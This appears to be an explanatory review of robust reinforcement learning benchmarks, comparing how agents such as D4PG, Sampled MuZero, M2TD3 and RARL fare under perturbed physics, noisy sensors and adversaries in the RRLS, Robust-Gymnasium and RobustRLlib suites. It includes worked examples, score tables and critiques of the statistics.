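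The humanoid results are better evidence that the changes have an added effect in combination. If their separate effects simply compounded, each of the ten changes would have to reduce the score by about 20% to produce D4PG's result, and by about 47% to produce DMPO's. Those losses are not mild, so combining the changes must have done something more. It may have made the body much harder to balance, or it may have slowed learning. A humanoid earns almost nothing until it can stand, so an agent that needed 40,000 episodes to learn to stand would score about 1 after 30,000. Longer training runs could separate the two explanations.

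The benchmark also reports a single mean return, although its designers had wanted a broader measure. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argued that the worst case can matter more than the average and that evaluators should report each component of the reward separately.

### Agents that did better

In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested STAC, an agent that adjusts its own learning settings during training, such as how much weight it gives to later rewards. A second version, STACX, also trains extra policies and value estimates to help its network learn useful features. Both trained for 30 million steps, about the same as D4PG and DMPO, but with three seeds instead of five. Both had higher average scores than D4PG and DMPO on the combined benchmark, and STAC came close to a perfect score on the cart-pole and the quadruped at the Easy level.

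Sampled MuZero brought a larger improvement. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) also tested it with three seeds, in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*. The agent learns a model of how the task responds to actions and uses it to plan. Before each move, it samples 20 possible actions and runs 50 simulations of what might follow.

| Task | STACX, Easy | STACX, Medium | STACX, Hard | Sampled MuZero, Easy | Sampled MuZero, Medium | Sampled MuZero, Hard |
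|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole:swingup | 734 | 399 | 135 | 861 | 517 | 245 |
| walker:walk | 488 | 94 | 58 | 960 | 449 | 71 |
| quadruped:walk | 866 | 466 | 352 | 987 | 946 | 348 |
| humanoid:walk | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 289 | 109 | 1.2 |

STACX's advantage over D4PG is uneven. It did much better on the cart-pole and quadruped at Easy and Medium, but slightly worse on the walker at Easy, where D4PG's original score was 514 (reprinted as 512 by Hubert and colleagues). STACX made little or no progress on the humanoid, whereas D4PG scored 103 at Easy. That failure may have little to do with the perturbations, since Zahavy and colleagues could not solve the unperturbed humanoid tasks with any of their agents either.

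Sampled MuZero beat the other three agents on every task at Easy and Medium. It averaged 774 over the four tasks at Easy and 505 at Medium, compared with about 470 and 130 for D4PG. With the Easy perturbations, it scored 861 on cart-pole and 960 on walker, only slightly below the 869 and 975 it scored when Hubert and colleagues trained it on the undisturbed versions from camera images.

These results also show that Hard is more difficult than Medium. Sampled MuZero scored 946 on the quadruped at Medium and 348 at Hard, and its walker score fell from 449 to 71. D4PG's scores did not reveal this difference because it was already too weak at Medium. The humanoid scores of 289 and 109 are low, but they show that the body can still be controlled at Easy and Medium.

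At the Hard level, Sampled MuZero averaged 166, about 30 points more than STACX, but 27 of those points came from the cart-pole. On the quadruped it scored 4 points less than STACX, on the walker it scored only 8 points more than the best earlier agent, and on the humanoid all four agents scored between 1 and 1.5. Hubert and colleagues therefore overstate the Hard results when they say that Sampled MuZero significantly outperformed the earlier agents at all three levels.

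### Why the newer agents improved

Memory is one likely reason. Standard D4PG and DMPO choose each action from the current observation alone, so they have no earlier reading to use when a sensor drops out and no record of the commands still in the queue when commands are late. STAC, STACX and Sampled MuZero each contain an LSTM, a kind of network that carries information from one step to the next. With it, an agent can remember the last good reading, average out some of the noise and allow for commands already sent.

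Hubert and colleagues added the LSTM because the benchmark hides part of the state. During training, the LSTM covered about 32 steps of history. That is longer than the combined action and observation delay of 18 steps at the Hard level but shorter than the 40-step reward delay, so linking an action to its reward would still have been difficult.

STAC's results fit this explanation. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that agents of its type usually fall behind the best algorithms on undisturbed Control Suite tasks, but STAC overtook D4PG and DMPO on the perturbed tasks. Self-tuning also contributed, since STAC beat IMPALA, a similar agent with the same memory but fixed settings.

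However, neither paper isolates the effect of memory, which would require adding an LSTM to D4PG or removing it from one of the newer agents. Sampled MuZero also had planning and a large network. Hubert and colleagues retrained D4PG and DMPO with bigger networks to make the comparison fairer on the undisturbed tasks, but for the combined benchmark they used the published scores of the original, smaller agents. It is therefore unclear how much of Sampled MuZero's lead comes from planning.

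It is also unclear how much room for improvement remains at Hard. An agent with a good memory might make better use than these did of a sensor that gives a live reading one step in nine. But memory can't remove the noise on the commands, because that noise is added after the policy chooses an action. One way to estimate the best achievable score would be to train a controller that receives the true state at every step while its commands remain noisy and late. If even that controller could not keep the walker upright, a score of 71 would not reflect badly on the learning algorithm.

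## How does the Robust RL Suite search for the worst case?

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), which Zouitine and colleagues released in June 2024, uses the worst-case return as its main score. It runs a finished controller in up to a thousand versions of one task and reports both the lowest return and the mean. The Real-World RL suite reports a mean return, which can hide a complete failure on one kind of floor.

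RRLS has six MuJoCo tasks. Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker have to move forward, HumanoidStandup has to get a human-like body off the floor, and InvertedPendulum has to balance a pole on a cart. Nearly all of the suite's perturbations change the physics. Unlike the Real-World RL suite, it has no delayed signals or faulty sensors.

### Reading and setting the physics

A Gymnasium task has two main functions. One starts an episode, and the other applies an action and returns the next observation and reward. RRLS adds `get_params`, which reads the physical parameters, and `set_params`, which changes them. For Hopper, the parameters are the friction of the floor and the masses of the torso, thigh, leg and foot.

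SuReLI, the research team behind the code, documents two ways to change a parameter's value. A researcher can pass in the new value at the start of an episode or call `set_params` between two steps, for example to double the mass of Hopper's torso while it is in the air. The two methods correspond to different kinds of opponent and can favour different controllers.

Five of the tasks have ready-made ranges for one, two or three parameters. For Walker, the one-parameter version varies floor friction, the two-parameter version adds torso mass, and the three-parameter version adds thigh mass. The pendulum has only two parameters to vary, pole mass and cart mass. All these ranges follow Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), who introduced M2TD3 in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*.

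A second kind of perturbation applies external forces to parts of the body. In Hopper, the force acts on the foot and has two components, one for each direction. In Ant, forces act on the torso and both front legs, for six components in total.

### A thousand versions of one task

To estimate the worst case, RRLS divides each parameter's interval into ten and tests every combination. One parameter gives 10 environments, two give 100 and three give 1,000. The parameters stay fixed throughout each episode. If *R̄ₖ* is the controller's mean return in environment *k*, and there are *K* environments, the two scores are

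$$\hat{J}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \bar{R}_k, \qquad \hat{J}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{R}_k$$

Testing one controller on three parameters can take 5 million simulation steps, as many as training it took. Zouitine and colleagues run five episodes in each environment, and an episode can last 1,000 steps.

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of environments by ten. The same grid over Ant's six force components would need a million environments and up to 5 billion steps. It would still cover only forces that stay constant for a whole episode, and a sudden shove just as a foot lands may do more harm than a steady push. A researcher can choose a coarser grid with three values per component, which would need only 729 environments, but most of the range would then lie far from any tested point.

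Gaps between grid points are a concern even with three parameters. Neighbouring friction values on Walker's grid are about 0.4 apart, more than half the default friction of 0.7. If the controller does worst somewhere between two grid points, the score will be too high. The score can also be too low, because the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages tends to come from a point where the five episodes happened to go badly. Tanabe and colleagues ran 30 episodes at each point, which reduces the error from noise but not the error from gaps.

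### Five ways to train a controller

Zouitine and colleagues built all five baselines on the same learning algorithm, TD3, so the baselines differ mainly in what each controller trains against.

Plain TD3 trains only in the nominal environment. It works much like D4PG, but it trains two networks, called *critics*, to estimate the return and learns from the lower of their estimates. It does this because a policy that follows one critic's estimates also learns to exploit that critic's mistakes.

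Domain randomization here means training TD3 with parameters drawn at random at the start of each episode. The agent does not observe these parameters.

RARL replaces the random draw with an opponent. In the original version, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), a second network receives the same state as the controller and applies forces to chosen points on the body. Its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. The two networks train in turns, each frozen while the other learns. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a physical model act like extra forces. For instance, a stickier floor resembles a backward push on the foot, so a controller that can withstand the worst pushes should also work on that floor.

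Taking turns can go wrong, and Tanabe and colleagues give a small example. Let the controller choose a number *x* to make the following function large, while the adversary chooses *y* to make it small:

$$f(x, y) = y^2 - x^2 + c\,xy$$

For a given *y*, the controller's best choice is *x* = *cy*/2. For a given *x*, the adversary's best choice is *y* = −*cx*/2. The only stable solution is *x* = *y* = 0, but if *c* is greater than 2, taking turns moves the players away from it. With *c* = 4 and a start at *x* = 1, the adversary chooses −2, the controller −4, the adversary 8 and the controller 16. If both players move at the same time by a small step along their own slopes, they spiral in to zero. With a step size of 0.1, they get about 11% closer each time.

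RARL limits how long each side trains per turn, so it doesn't have to blow up like this. But Tanabe and colleagues point out that its critic has no information about what the adversary is currently doing, so the value of the same action in the same state keeps changing as the adversary learns. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the controller, which makes its disturbances too aggressive for stable training.

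In the published RRLS results, RARL's adversary probably set masses and friction instead of applying forces. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) report the same RARL scores in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, where the adversary can choose new physical parameters at every step.

NR-MDP has an adversary that interferes with the controller's commands. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) introduced it in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. If the controller chooses action *a* and the adversary chooses *b*, the motors carry out

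$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b$$

With α = 0.1, a full-strength command of 1 becomes 0.8 when the adversary chooses −1. Tessler and colleagues also studied a version in which the adversary takes over completely with probability α, so the interference is occasional and strong rather than steady. RRLS names its wrapper after that second version but uses the mixing formula with α and 1 − α swapped, so α = 0.1 in the original paper corresponds to α = 0.9 in RRLS.

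M2TD3 searches the range of physical parameters directly. If ω stands for a setting of those parameters, such as one friction value and two masses, its critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*, ω), the return to expect under that particular setting. The same network can therefore estimate how the current policy would do with a heavier torso or on a slicker floor. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a setting for the next episode, at first from the whole range and later near the current candidates for the worst case.
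2. Run the episode, store the setting with each step, and train the critic on the stored data.
3. For each of five candidates, average the critic's estimates over a batch of stored states, and find the candidate with the lowest average.
4. Move the policy slightly to raise that average, and move the candidate slightly to lower it.
5. Replace any candidate that has come too close to another or has rarely been the worst.

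With only one candidate, the policy might improve around one bad setting while getting worse at another. Tanabe and colleagues tested this on a pendulum with a varying pole mass. The worst-case return was 822 with five candidates and 577 with one. With five candidates, it fell to 541 when the algorithm did not replace those that were rarely the worst. Dropping the rule about close candidates did no harm, with a return of 907.

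This search takes much less computation than a grid search because it follows the slope of the critic's estimate and needs no separate test runs. But it depends on the critic's estimates being accurate for settings the agent may have rarely tried.

### Opponents that can change the floor mid-stride

The RRLS grid is a static test, while the adversaries in RARL and NR-MDP can act differently at every step. Whether this difference matters depends on a property called *rectangularity*.

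For each state *s* and action *a*, let 𝒫₍ₛ,ₐ₎ be the set of possible probability distributions over the next state. The uncertainty set is rectangular if the opponent, which the theory calls "nature", can choose from each of these sets independently:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}$$

The worst case then splits into many small problems, one for each state and action. If *V*(*s*) is the best return that the agent can guarantee from state *s*, and γ is the discount factor, then

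$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right]$$

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that static and dynamic opponents give the same guaranteed return in this case, if both sides choose based only on the current state. An opponent that can make a separate choice for every state and action gains nothing by changing that choice when the same state and action recur.

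Zouitine and colleagues call the RRLS ranges "non-rectangular", which is confusing because the ranges are boxes. The term refers to the transition rules, not the shape of the parameter range. One friction value applies in every state, so the worst case cannot combine a slippery floor when Walker pushes off with a high-friction floor when it swings its leg forward.

As a made-up example, suppose a long stride earns 10 points for the push-off unless the floor is slippery, and another 10 for the swing unless the floor is sticky. A cautious shuffle earns 8 points on any floor.

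| Gait (invented returns) | Slippery throughout | Sticky throughout | Worse floor at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the floor stays the same, the long stride scores 10 points in its worst case and the shuffle scores 8. The shuffle has the better worst case if the floor can change mid-stride, so training against a dynamic adversary can produce a controller that is too cautious for a test in which the floor stays the same.

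The equation for *V* is also no longer a reliable shortcut. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that solving the problem state by state works in general only for rectangular sets, including a looser kind in which nature's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Suilen and colleagues report that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The best policy may also need memory, because earlier slips are evidence about which floor this is. RRLS can still estimate the worst case because the computation its grid needs depends on the number of parameters, which is at most three, and not on the number of states.

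I think M2TD3 is better described as a method for the static problem, although Zouitine and colleagues describe it as one for the dynamic problem. Its candidates do not depend on the state, its critic assumes the parameters will stay the same for the rest of the episode, and Tanabe and colleagues designed it for that situation.

They also compared their method with M3DDPG, which assumes the opponent can choose again at the next step. When both used the same underlying learning algorithm, their method had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks. This is what one would expect if M3DDPG were training policies against an opponent stronger than any on the grid, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

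### What the baselines scored

Zouitine and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps with ten random seeds, on the three-parameter versions of every task except the pendulum. On each task, plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 by definition. These are the averages over the five tasks, each with the average of the five tasks' standard deviations:

| Method | Worst-case return | Average-case return |
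|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

The ranking looks tidy, with M2TD3 first in the worst case and domain randomization first on average, each at the thing it trains for. But the spreads are very large, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that in many environments they rule out statistical conclusions. The worst-case scores for the separate tasks show where the problem lies:

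| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 ± 0.27 | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.30 | −0.25 ± 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | −0.10 ± 0.24 |
| Hopper | 1.00 ± 0.65 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | −0.31 ± 0.40 |
| HumanoidStandup | 1.00 ± 3.32 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | −2.22 ± 1.51 |
| Walker | 1.00 ± 0.63 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |

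The standard error of a mean over ten runs is about a third of the standard deviation. By that measure, M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization is clear on Ant but only tentative on Walker. On the other three tasks, their worst-case results are too close to tell apart. Domain randomization's lead in average return is clear on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The experiment therefore supports domain randomization's advantage on average more strongly than M2TD3's advantage in the worst case.

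Zouitine and colleagues suggest that worst-case training adds little on HalfCheetah because the body stays well balanced even when its mass or the friction changes.

RARL did better than plain TD3 in the worst case but worse on average, a tradeoff that is worthwhile only if the worst case is all that matters. Domain randomization also had the higher worst-case score on three of the five tasks, although it does not optimize for the worst case.

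NR-MDP's low scores need careful interpretation. Most of its worst-case deficit comes from HumanoidStandup, the noisiest task. Its training also disturbed the commands but left the body unchanged, so the grid tested it on perturbations absent from training. Tessler and colleagues found that their method helped with changes in mass, but it did not help here.

RRLS can also run a controller against the adversary it trained with. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP scored about 11,000 points against its own adversary but averaged about 1,400 on the grid. RARL scored below zero against its own adversary on the same task. Zouitine and colleagues caution against ranking the two methods this way, because the two adversaries have different powers. A controller's own adversary is also a weak test, because the controller has already trained against it for millions of steps.

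### Slower adversaries and better searches

If RARL performs poorly because its adversary can change the body too freely, slowing the adversary should help. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* tested this by letting the parameters move by at most a thousandth of their range per step. On the same fixed grid, RARL's average worst-case score rose from 0.33 to 0.92, and its average-case score rose from −0.30 to 1.53. The worst-case scores again have large spreads, but the improvement in the average-case score is unlikely to be due to chance.

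The same study froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it for 5 million steps, with the same speed limit. This is a fairer test than reusing the adversary the controller trained against. Domain randomization scored 1.47 and M2TD3 1.0, the reverse of their order on the fixed grid. A slow adversary may need most of an episode to reach the worst settings, so the controller spends much of its time in milder ones, where domain randomization does well. The adversaries' training curves fell quickly and then levelled off, which suggests that they had learned what they could but does not prove that they had found the worst sequence of changes.

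*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) introduces IWOCS, which trains controllers in fixed environments instead of against an adversary that learns alongside them. IWOCS trains an ordinary controller, finds the environment where that controller does worst, trains another controller there, combines the two and repeats. In each state, the combined controller follows the member with the lowest estimated return.

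On 11 tasks with two or three varying parameters, IWOCS had an average worst-case score of 2.04, again on a scale where M2TD3 scores 1. Much of that lead comes from the two versions of Hopper, where IWOCS scored 6.52 and 4.94. Its average over the other nine tasks is about 1.2, and it did much worse than M2TD3 on Ant.

That version of IWOCS used a grid to find each worst environment. A second version used CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples parameter settings and gradually shifts its sampling towards those with the lowest returns. This version scored 1.88, nearly as much as the grid version. A search over Ant's six force components would need a method that can handle more parameters than a grid can. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson expect CMA-ES to do so, but they tested it on no more than three.

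## What do Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib add?

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite has six tasks and changes little except their physics. Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, has more than sixty tasks and can also disturb what the agent observes, the rewards it receives and the commands it sends. RobustRLlib followed in October 2026, and Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi worked on both. It mainly adds a collection of ready-made learning algorithms that are all evaluated on the same test.

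### Sixty tasks from eleven families

Robust-Gymnasium takes its tasks from eleven existing families. One consists of MuJoCo tasks such as Hopper and Ant. In others, a robot arm does kitchen tasks such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, or a robotic hand turns an egg or a pen. Nine tasks add safety limits, such as a maximum speed, and twelve split control of one body among several agents. In a new task, one robot arm tries to open a door while a second tries to stop it.

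According to the *Overview* page of its documentation, Robust-Gymnasium has at least 170 tasks. That figure may include variants, since the project's lists put four versions of Ant in a single row.

Some disturbances work only with some task families. In Gu and colleagues' lists, the MuJoCo tasks allow changes to the dynamics, but the Fetch robot arm and multi-agent tasks allow only disturbed observations, actions and rewards.

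### One step with every module active

Gu and colleagues call the parts that cause trouble *disruptors*. There is one for observations (including the observed reward), one for actions and one for the environment. Suppose all of them are active while HalfCheetah runs. With invented numbers, one step goes like this:

1. The environment module sets the physics, for example gravity at 1.5 times its normal strength.
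2. The simulator produces the true state *s*, in which the torso leans forward by 0.10 radians, and the true reward, 3.0.
3. The observation module alters both, so the agent receives a lean of 0.22 radians and a reward of 2.6.
4. The policy responds to the false reading with a command of 0.5 for one of the thigh motors.
5. The action module reduces that command to 0.4.
6. The simulator applies 0.4 to the true body under the stronger gravity, and the next step begins.

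If *D*ₛ is the change to the observed state and *D*ₐ the change to the action, then

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid D_s(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, D_a(a_t))$$

The false lean of 0.22 radians does harm only by leading the policy to choose a worse command, because it never enters the simulator. The score uses the true reward of 3.0, although an agent that is still learning receives only the 2.6.

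The Ant code in *Disruptor Modules*, another page of Robust-Gymnasium's documentation, could not run this exact example. Its one setting, `noise_factor`, selects a single target: the observation, the action, the reward, joint resistance or body shape. Gu and colleagues list combinations of disruptors as a feature, but someone starting from the Ant code would have to write part of the combination themselves.

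### Four modes and a language model

Each disruptor can work in one or more *modes*. A *random* disturbance adds a number drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. An *adversarial* disturbance is the most harmful change found within a permitted range. An *internal dynamic shift* changes the robot itself, for instance by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An *external disturbance* changes the surroundings, perhaps by adding wind or moving the table away from a robot arm.

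These categories overlap because "random" and "adversarial" describe how to choose a value, while "internal" and "external" describe what changes. For example, a torso mass drawn at random is both random and internal.

The user also decides when a disruptor acts. It can act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments, and during training, testing or both. In one experiment on Ant, Gu and colleagues disturbed PPO's observations every 50 or every 100 steps, and disturbing them every 50 steps did more damage.

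Any algorithm can serve as the adversary, and Gu and colleagues feature a large language model. At set intervals, the program sends the model the agent's observation, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted range for the noise. The prompt contains instructions to act as an adversary and, if the reward has risen, to revise the observation slightly. The agent then acts on the revised observation.

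They tested this on PPO learning to control Ant, with an attack every 100 steps and noise between 0.2 and 0.8. The language model reduced the return more than uniform random noise from the same range. It is hard to say how much skill this took, because uniform noise from that range averages 0.5, and an adversary that always added 0.8 might also outperform it without knowing anything about the task. The published prompt does not specify which numbers are joint angles and which are speeds, so the model had little information for choosing its attacks.

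A comparison with a trained adversary, such as the one in ATLA (described below), would show whether the language model comes close to the worst case. Using the language model as an adversary also requires many calls to it, about 4,000 over the training run of roughly 400,000 steps.

### What the first experiments found

The clearest numbers come from PPO on HalfCheetah. Gu and colleagues trained it without disturbances, then added Gaussian noise to either the observations or the actions:

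| Noise added after training (standard deviation) | Mean return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | |
| Observations, 0.1 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations, 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions, 0.1 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions, 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Observation noise looks far more harmful than command noise, but 0.1 is on a different scale in each case. Commands run from −1 to 1, whereas observations mix angles in radians with speeds. An error of 0.1 radians is nearly 6 degrees, which could easily upset a running gait, while an error of 0.1 metres per second is slight in a fast run.

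PPO's performance dropped less when the noise was also present during training. SAC also did worse under disturbance. PPO agents trained with noisy rewards sometimes did better in an undisturbed test than one trained normally. PCRPO, a method for tasks with safety limits, did better on Walker2d with disturbances than without. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may help. They used only three training seeds for these comparisons, so chance could also explain the improvements.

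They next tested OMPO, a method for learning when the dynamics change. Its Ant trained under gravity that rose and fell from one episode to the next:

$$g_i = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

where *i* is the episode number. Wind strength followed the same wave, between 0.8 and 1.2. OMPO did much worse than it did without disturbances, and Gu and colleagues attribute this to the changing conditions.

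If the comparison run used normal gravity, some of the loss may also come from the Ant's extra weight. Gravity in this test ranges from the normal 9.81 to 19.62 metres per second squared, so the disturbed Ant weighs 50% more than usual on average. Robust-Gymnasium has a setting that holds gravity at 14.715, and a run with it would separate the effect of the extra weight from the effect of varying gravity.

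The Hopper test avoids this problem because its torso and foot lengths vary around their normal values. OMPO's return fell in that test too. However, both lengths follow the same wave, so the test never combines a long torso with a short foot.

The last of these experiments compared three robust methods on two robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. In one task, the distance to a door varied together with the height of its handle, and in the other, an object's position varied together with its colour. RSC learned more steadily than ATLA, which trains against false observations, and DBC, which learns to ignore irrelevant details in its observations.

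RSC had an advantage here, because it is designed to stop a policy from relying on accidental correlations. For example, if red objects were always on the left during training, a policy might learn to reach left whenever it saw red. Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, who co-wrote Robust-Gymnasium, also helped to develop RSC. The variation was also present in both training and testing. If red objects stayed on the left throughout, relying on colour would never have hurt a policy's performance.

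### A kit or a common test?

Zouitine and colleagues set the perturbation ranges for training and testing in advance, whereas users of Robust-Gymnasium build their own test by choosing a task, a disruptor, a mode and a schedule. The sample script in Robust-Gymnasium's *Robust MuJoCo Tasks* loads a humanoid and adds Gaussian noise to its actions. Users can switch to another body or to uniform noise by changing one line.

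Configurable disturbances are useful for an engineer with a particular worry, such as a loose sensor. They are less useful for comparing published results, because two research groups can both report a score on "HalfCheetah with noise" and mean different tests. Just three signals, two noise distributions, two noise sizes, two intervals and two protocols give 48 tests of the same simulated robot. Gu and colleagues wanted to replace one-off environments, but their toolkit also makes it easier to build new ones. They acknowledge that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect an evaluation.

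An appendix proposes ranking random disturbances as easy and adversarial ones as hard. It also ranks tasks with fewer state and action dimensions as easier, so a researcher would move from Hopper, with 3 action dimensions, towards a humanoid with 51.

The scheme doesn't specify how large the disturbances should be, and its ranking by difficulty can be wrong. An adversary limited to tiny changes may do less harm than heavy random noise. A body with more joints can also be easier to control. At the Easy level of the Real-World RL suite, D4PG did better with the quadruped than with the two-legged walker, although the quadruped has twice as many motors.

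Robust-Gymnasium gives every group the same components for building tests. Its sample script also saves every setting to a file, so another group can repeat a test exactly if the first group publishes that file. If groups agreed on a few of these files in advance, they would have a common test.

### From collecting tasks to collecting algorithms

Chen and colleagues started with a different problem, that robust algorithms are hard to reuse. Each has its own code and training procedure, so anyone comparing several on a new task must first get them all running. By their count, the papers behind RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium each evaluated four robust algorithms, and the Real-World RL suite's paper evaluated none. RobustRLlib provides 17 robust algorithms through one interface, along with six standard ones for comparison.

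Some of these algorithms are *online* methods, which learn by acting in the simulator. Others are *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed recording of about a million steps and cannot try anything new. Chen and colleagues group the robust methods by how they change learning:

| Family | Methods | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Learner-centric, online | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC | Learn in normal physics, but with false observations or rewritten experience |
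| Environment-centric, online | RARL, domain randomization | Learn in altered physics or against outside forces |
| Learner-centric, offline | RFQI, RORL, ATLA | Learn cautiously where transitions or observations are uncertain |
| Data-centric, offline | RSC, RAMBO | Rewrite the recorded data or add to it |
| Generative, offline | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | Learn a model of the physics and train on the futures it generates |
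| Robust safe | RAMU, SPiDR | Allow for uncertain physics in both the reward and the safety limits |

Several of these resemble methods that other suites have tested. Like RARL, the online version of ATLA trains a policy against an adversary, but the adversary falsifies the observations instead of pushing the body. RFQI applies the robust equation for *V*(*s*) to recorded data. RAMBO learns a simulator from recorded data, then shifts it towards outcomes that are bad for the policy while keeping it close to the data.

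The total of 17 counts some methods twice. RARL and domain randomization each appear with two different underlying algorithms, and ATLA and RSC each have an online and an offline version. Some methods are also adaptations of earlier ones. For example, FWM replaces the diffusion model in an earlier method with another kind of generative model, so a low score for FWM would be only weak evidence against the original.

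### Writing a test down

This table shows how three of RobustRLlib's settings for Hopper fit its seven-part description of a perturbation:

| Entry | Weak motors | Weakening motors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dynamics | Dynamics | Observation |
| Factor | Motor strength | Motor strength | Sensor readings |
| Mode | Parametric (a set value) | Non-stationary | Stochastic (random) |
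| Magnitude | 0.8 times normal | From 1.0 to 0.8 times normal | Standard deviation of 0.1 |
| Resampling rule | Fixed | Fixed | New values at every step |
| Schedule | None | Steady decline over 1,000 steps | None |
| Seed | Not needed | Not needed | Any recorded number |

The scheme separates what changes from how it changes, which Robust-Gymnasium's four modes do not.

How often a perturbation is resampled can matter as much as its size. If a sensor error with a standard deviation of 0.1 is drawn independently at every step, its average over 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.02, but an error that stays the same for the whole episode doesn't average out.

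Even an exact noise size may not fully specify a perturbation. For Gaussian noise, RobustRLlib draws a separate random number for each reading or command, while the Ant code in Robust-Gymnasium's documentation draws one number per step and adds it to all eight motor commands. Both could be described as "Gaussian action noise of 0.1", but in the Ant code every motor is off by the same amount in the same direction, so the errors cannot cancel out between the legs.

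Testing two controllers with the same seed makes it less likely that a difference in their scores comes from one having had easier episodes.

### Twenty algorithms and 220 configurations

The library-wide comparison covers the six standard algorithms and 14 of the robust ones. It leaves out one version of domain randomization and the two robust safe methods, which Chen and colleagues test on more advanced robots. The comparison tests the eight online algorithms under 110 perturbation configurations on six tasks, including Hopper and a car-racing game. It tests the 12 offline algorithms under another 110 configurations, also on six tasks, three of which use the same bodies as the online tasks.

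Chen and colleagues froze every controller before testing it. With five training seeds and 20 episodes per configuration, they ran 11,000 test episodes per algorithm and 220,000 in total. To combine tasks with different scales, they converted each mean return *R̄* to a score:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

On Hopper, *R*ₘᵢₙ is a random policy's return and *R*ₘₐₓ is an expert's, so ten points equal about 325 units of return.

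Robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest severity level, Q1, and by 5.1 points at the most severe, Q4. On the walking and running tasks, those levels correspond to changes of 10% and 40% in gravity, body shape or motor strength. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

The robust methods' lead shrank by 5.2 points between Q1 and Q4, so they lost 5.2 points more than the standard methods. One would hope for the opposite from robustness training. This may partly be a floor effect, since two groups that both approach zero have to converge. But much of the advantage was already there at a 10% change, so some of the robust methods may simply be better controllers in general.

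The library-wide comparison also covers a narrow range of perturbations. Of its 220 configurations, 212 change the physics, for example through gravity, friction, wind or motor strength, and the other eight interfere with commands in a maze task. None disturbs observations, rewards or timing, so the comparison doesn't test ATLA against false observations, the perturbation it is designed to withstand. In separate experiments, Chen and colleagues examine other single sources of perturbation, combined perturbations, a humanoid robot, and a robot policy that works from camera images and language.

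The robust group also has a larger share of online methods, with six of 14 compared with two of six in the standard group. If online methods scored 30 points higher for unrelated reasons and every algorithm counted equally, this difference alone would put the robust group's average almost 3 points ahead.

### Where the gains come from

An appendix offers a better comparison, which sets each robust method against the standard algorithm it builds on. It is possible for ten of the 14 methods, because the other four have no matching standard algorithm in the test. The table gives average gains in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

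| Family | Methods with a match | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner-centric, online | 3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Environment-centric, online | 2 | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Learner-centric, offline | 1 | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Data-centric, offline | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
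| Generative, offline | 3 | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

If every method counts equally, the robust methods' average gain is 7.9 points over the standard group but only 4.1 over their own base algorithms. The two averages cover slightly different sets of methods, but about half of the robust group's lead appears to come from its choice of base algorithms.

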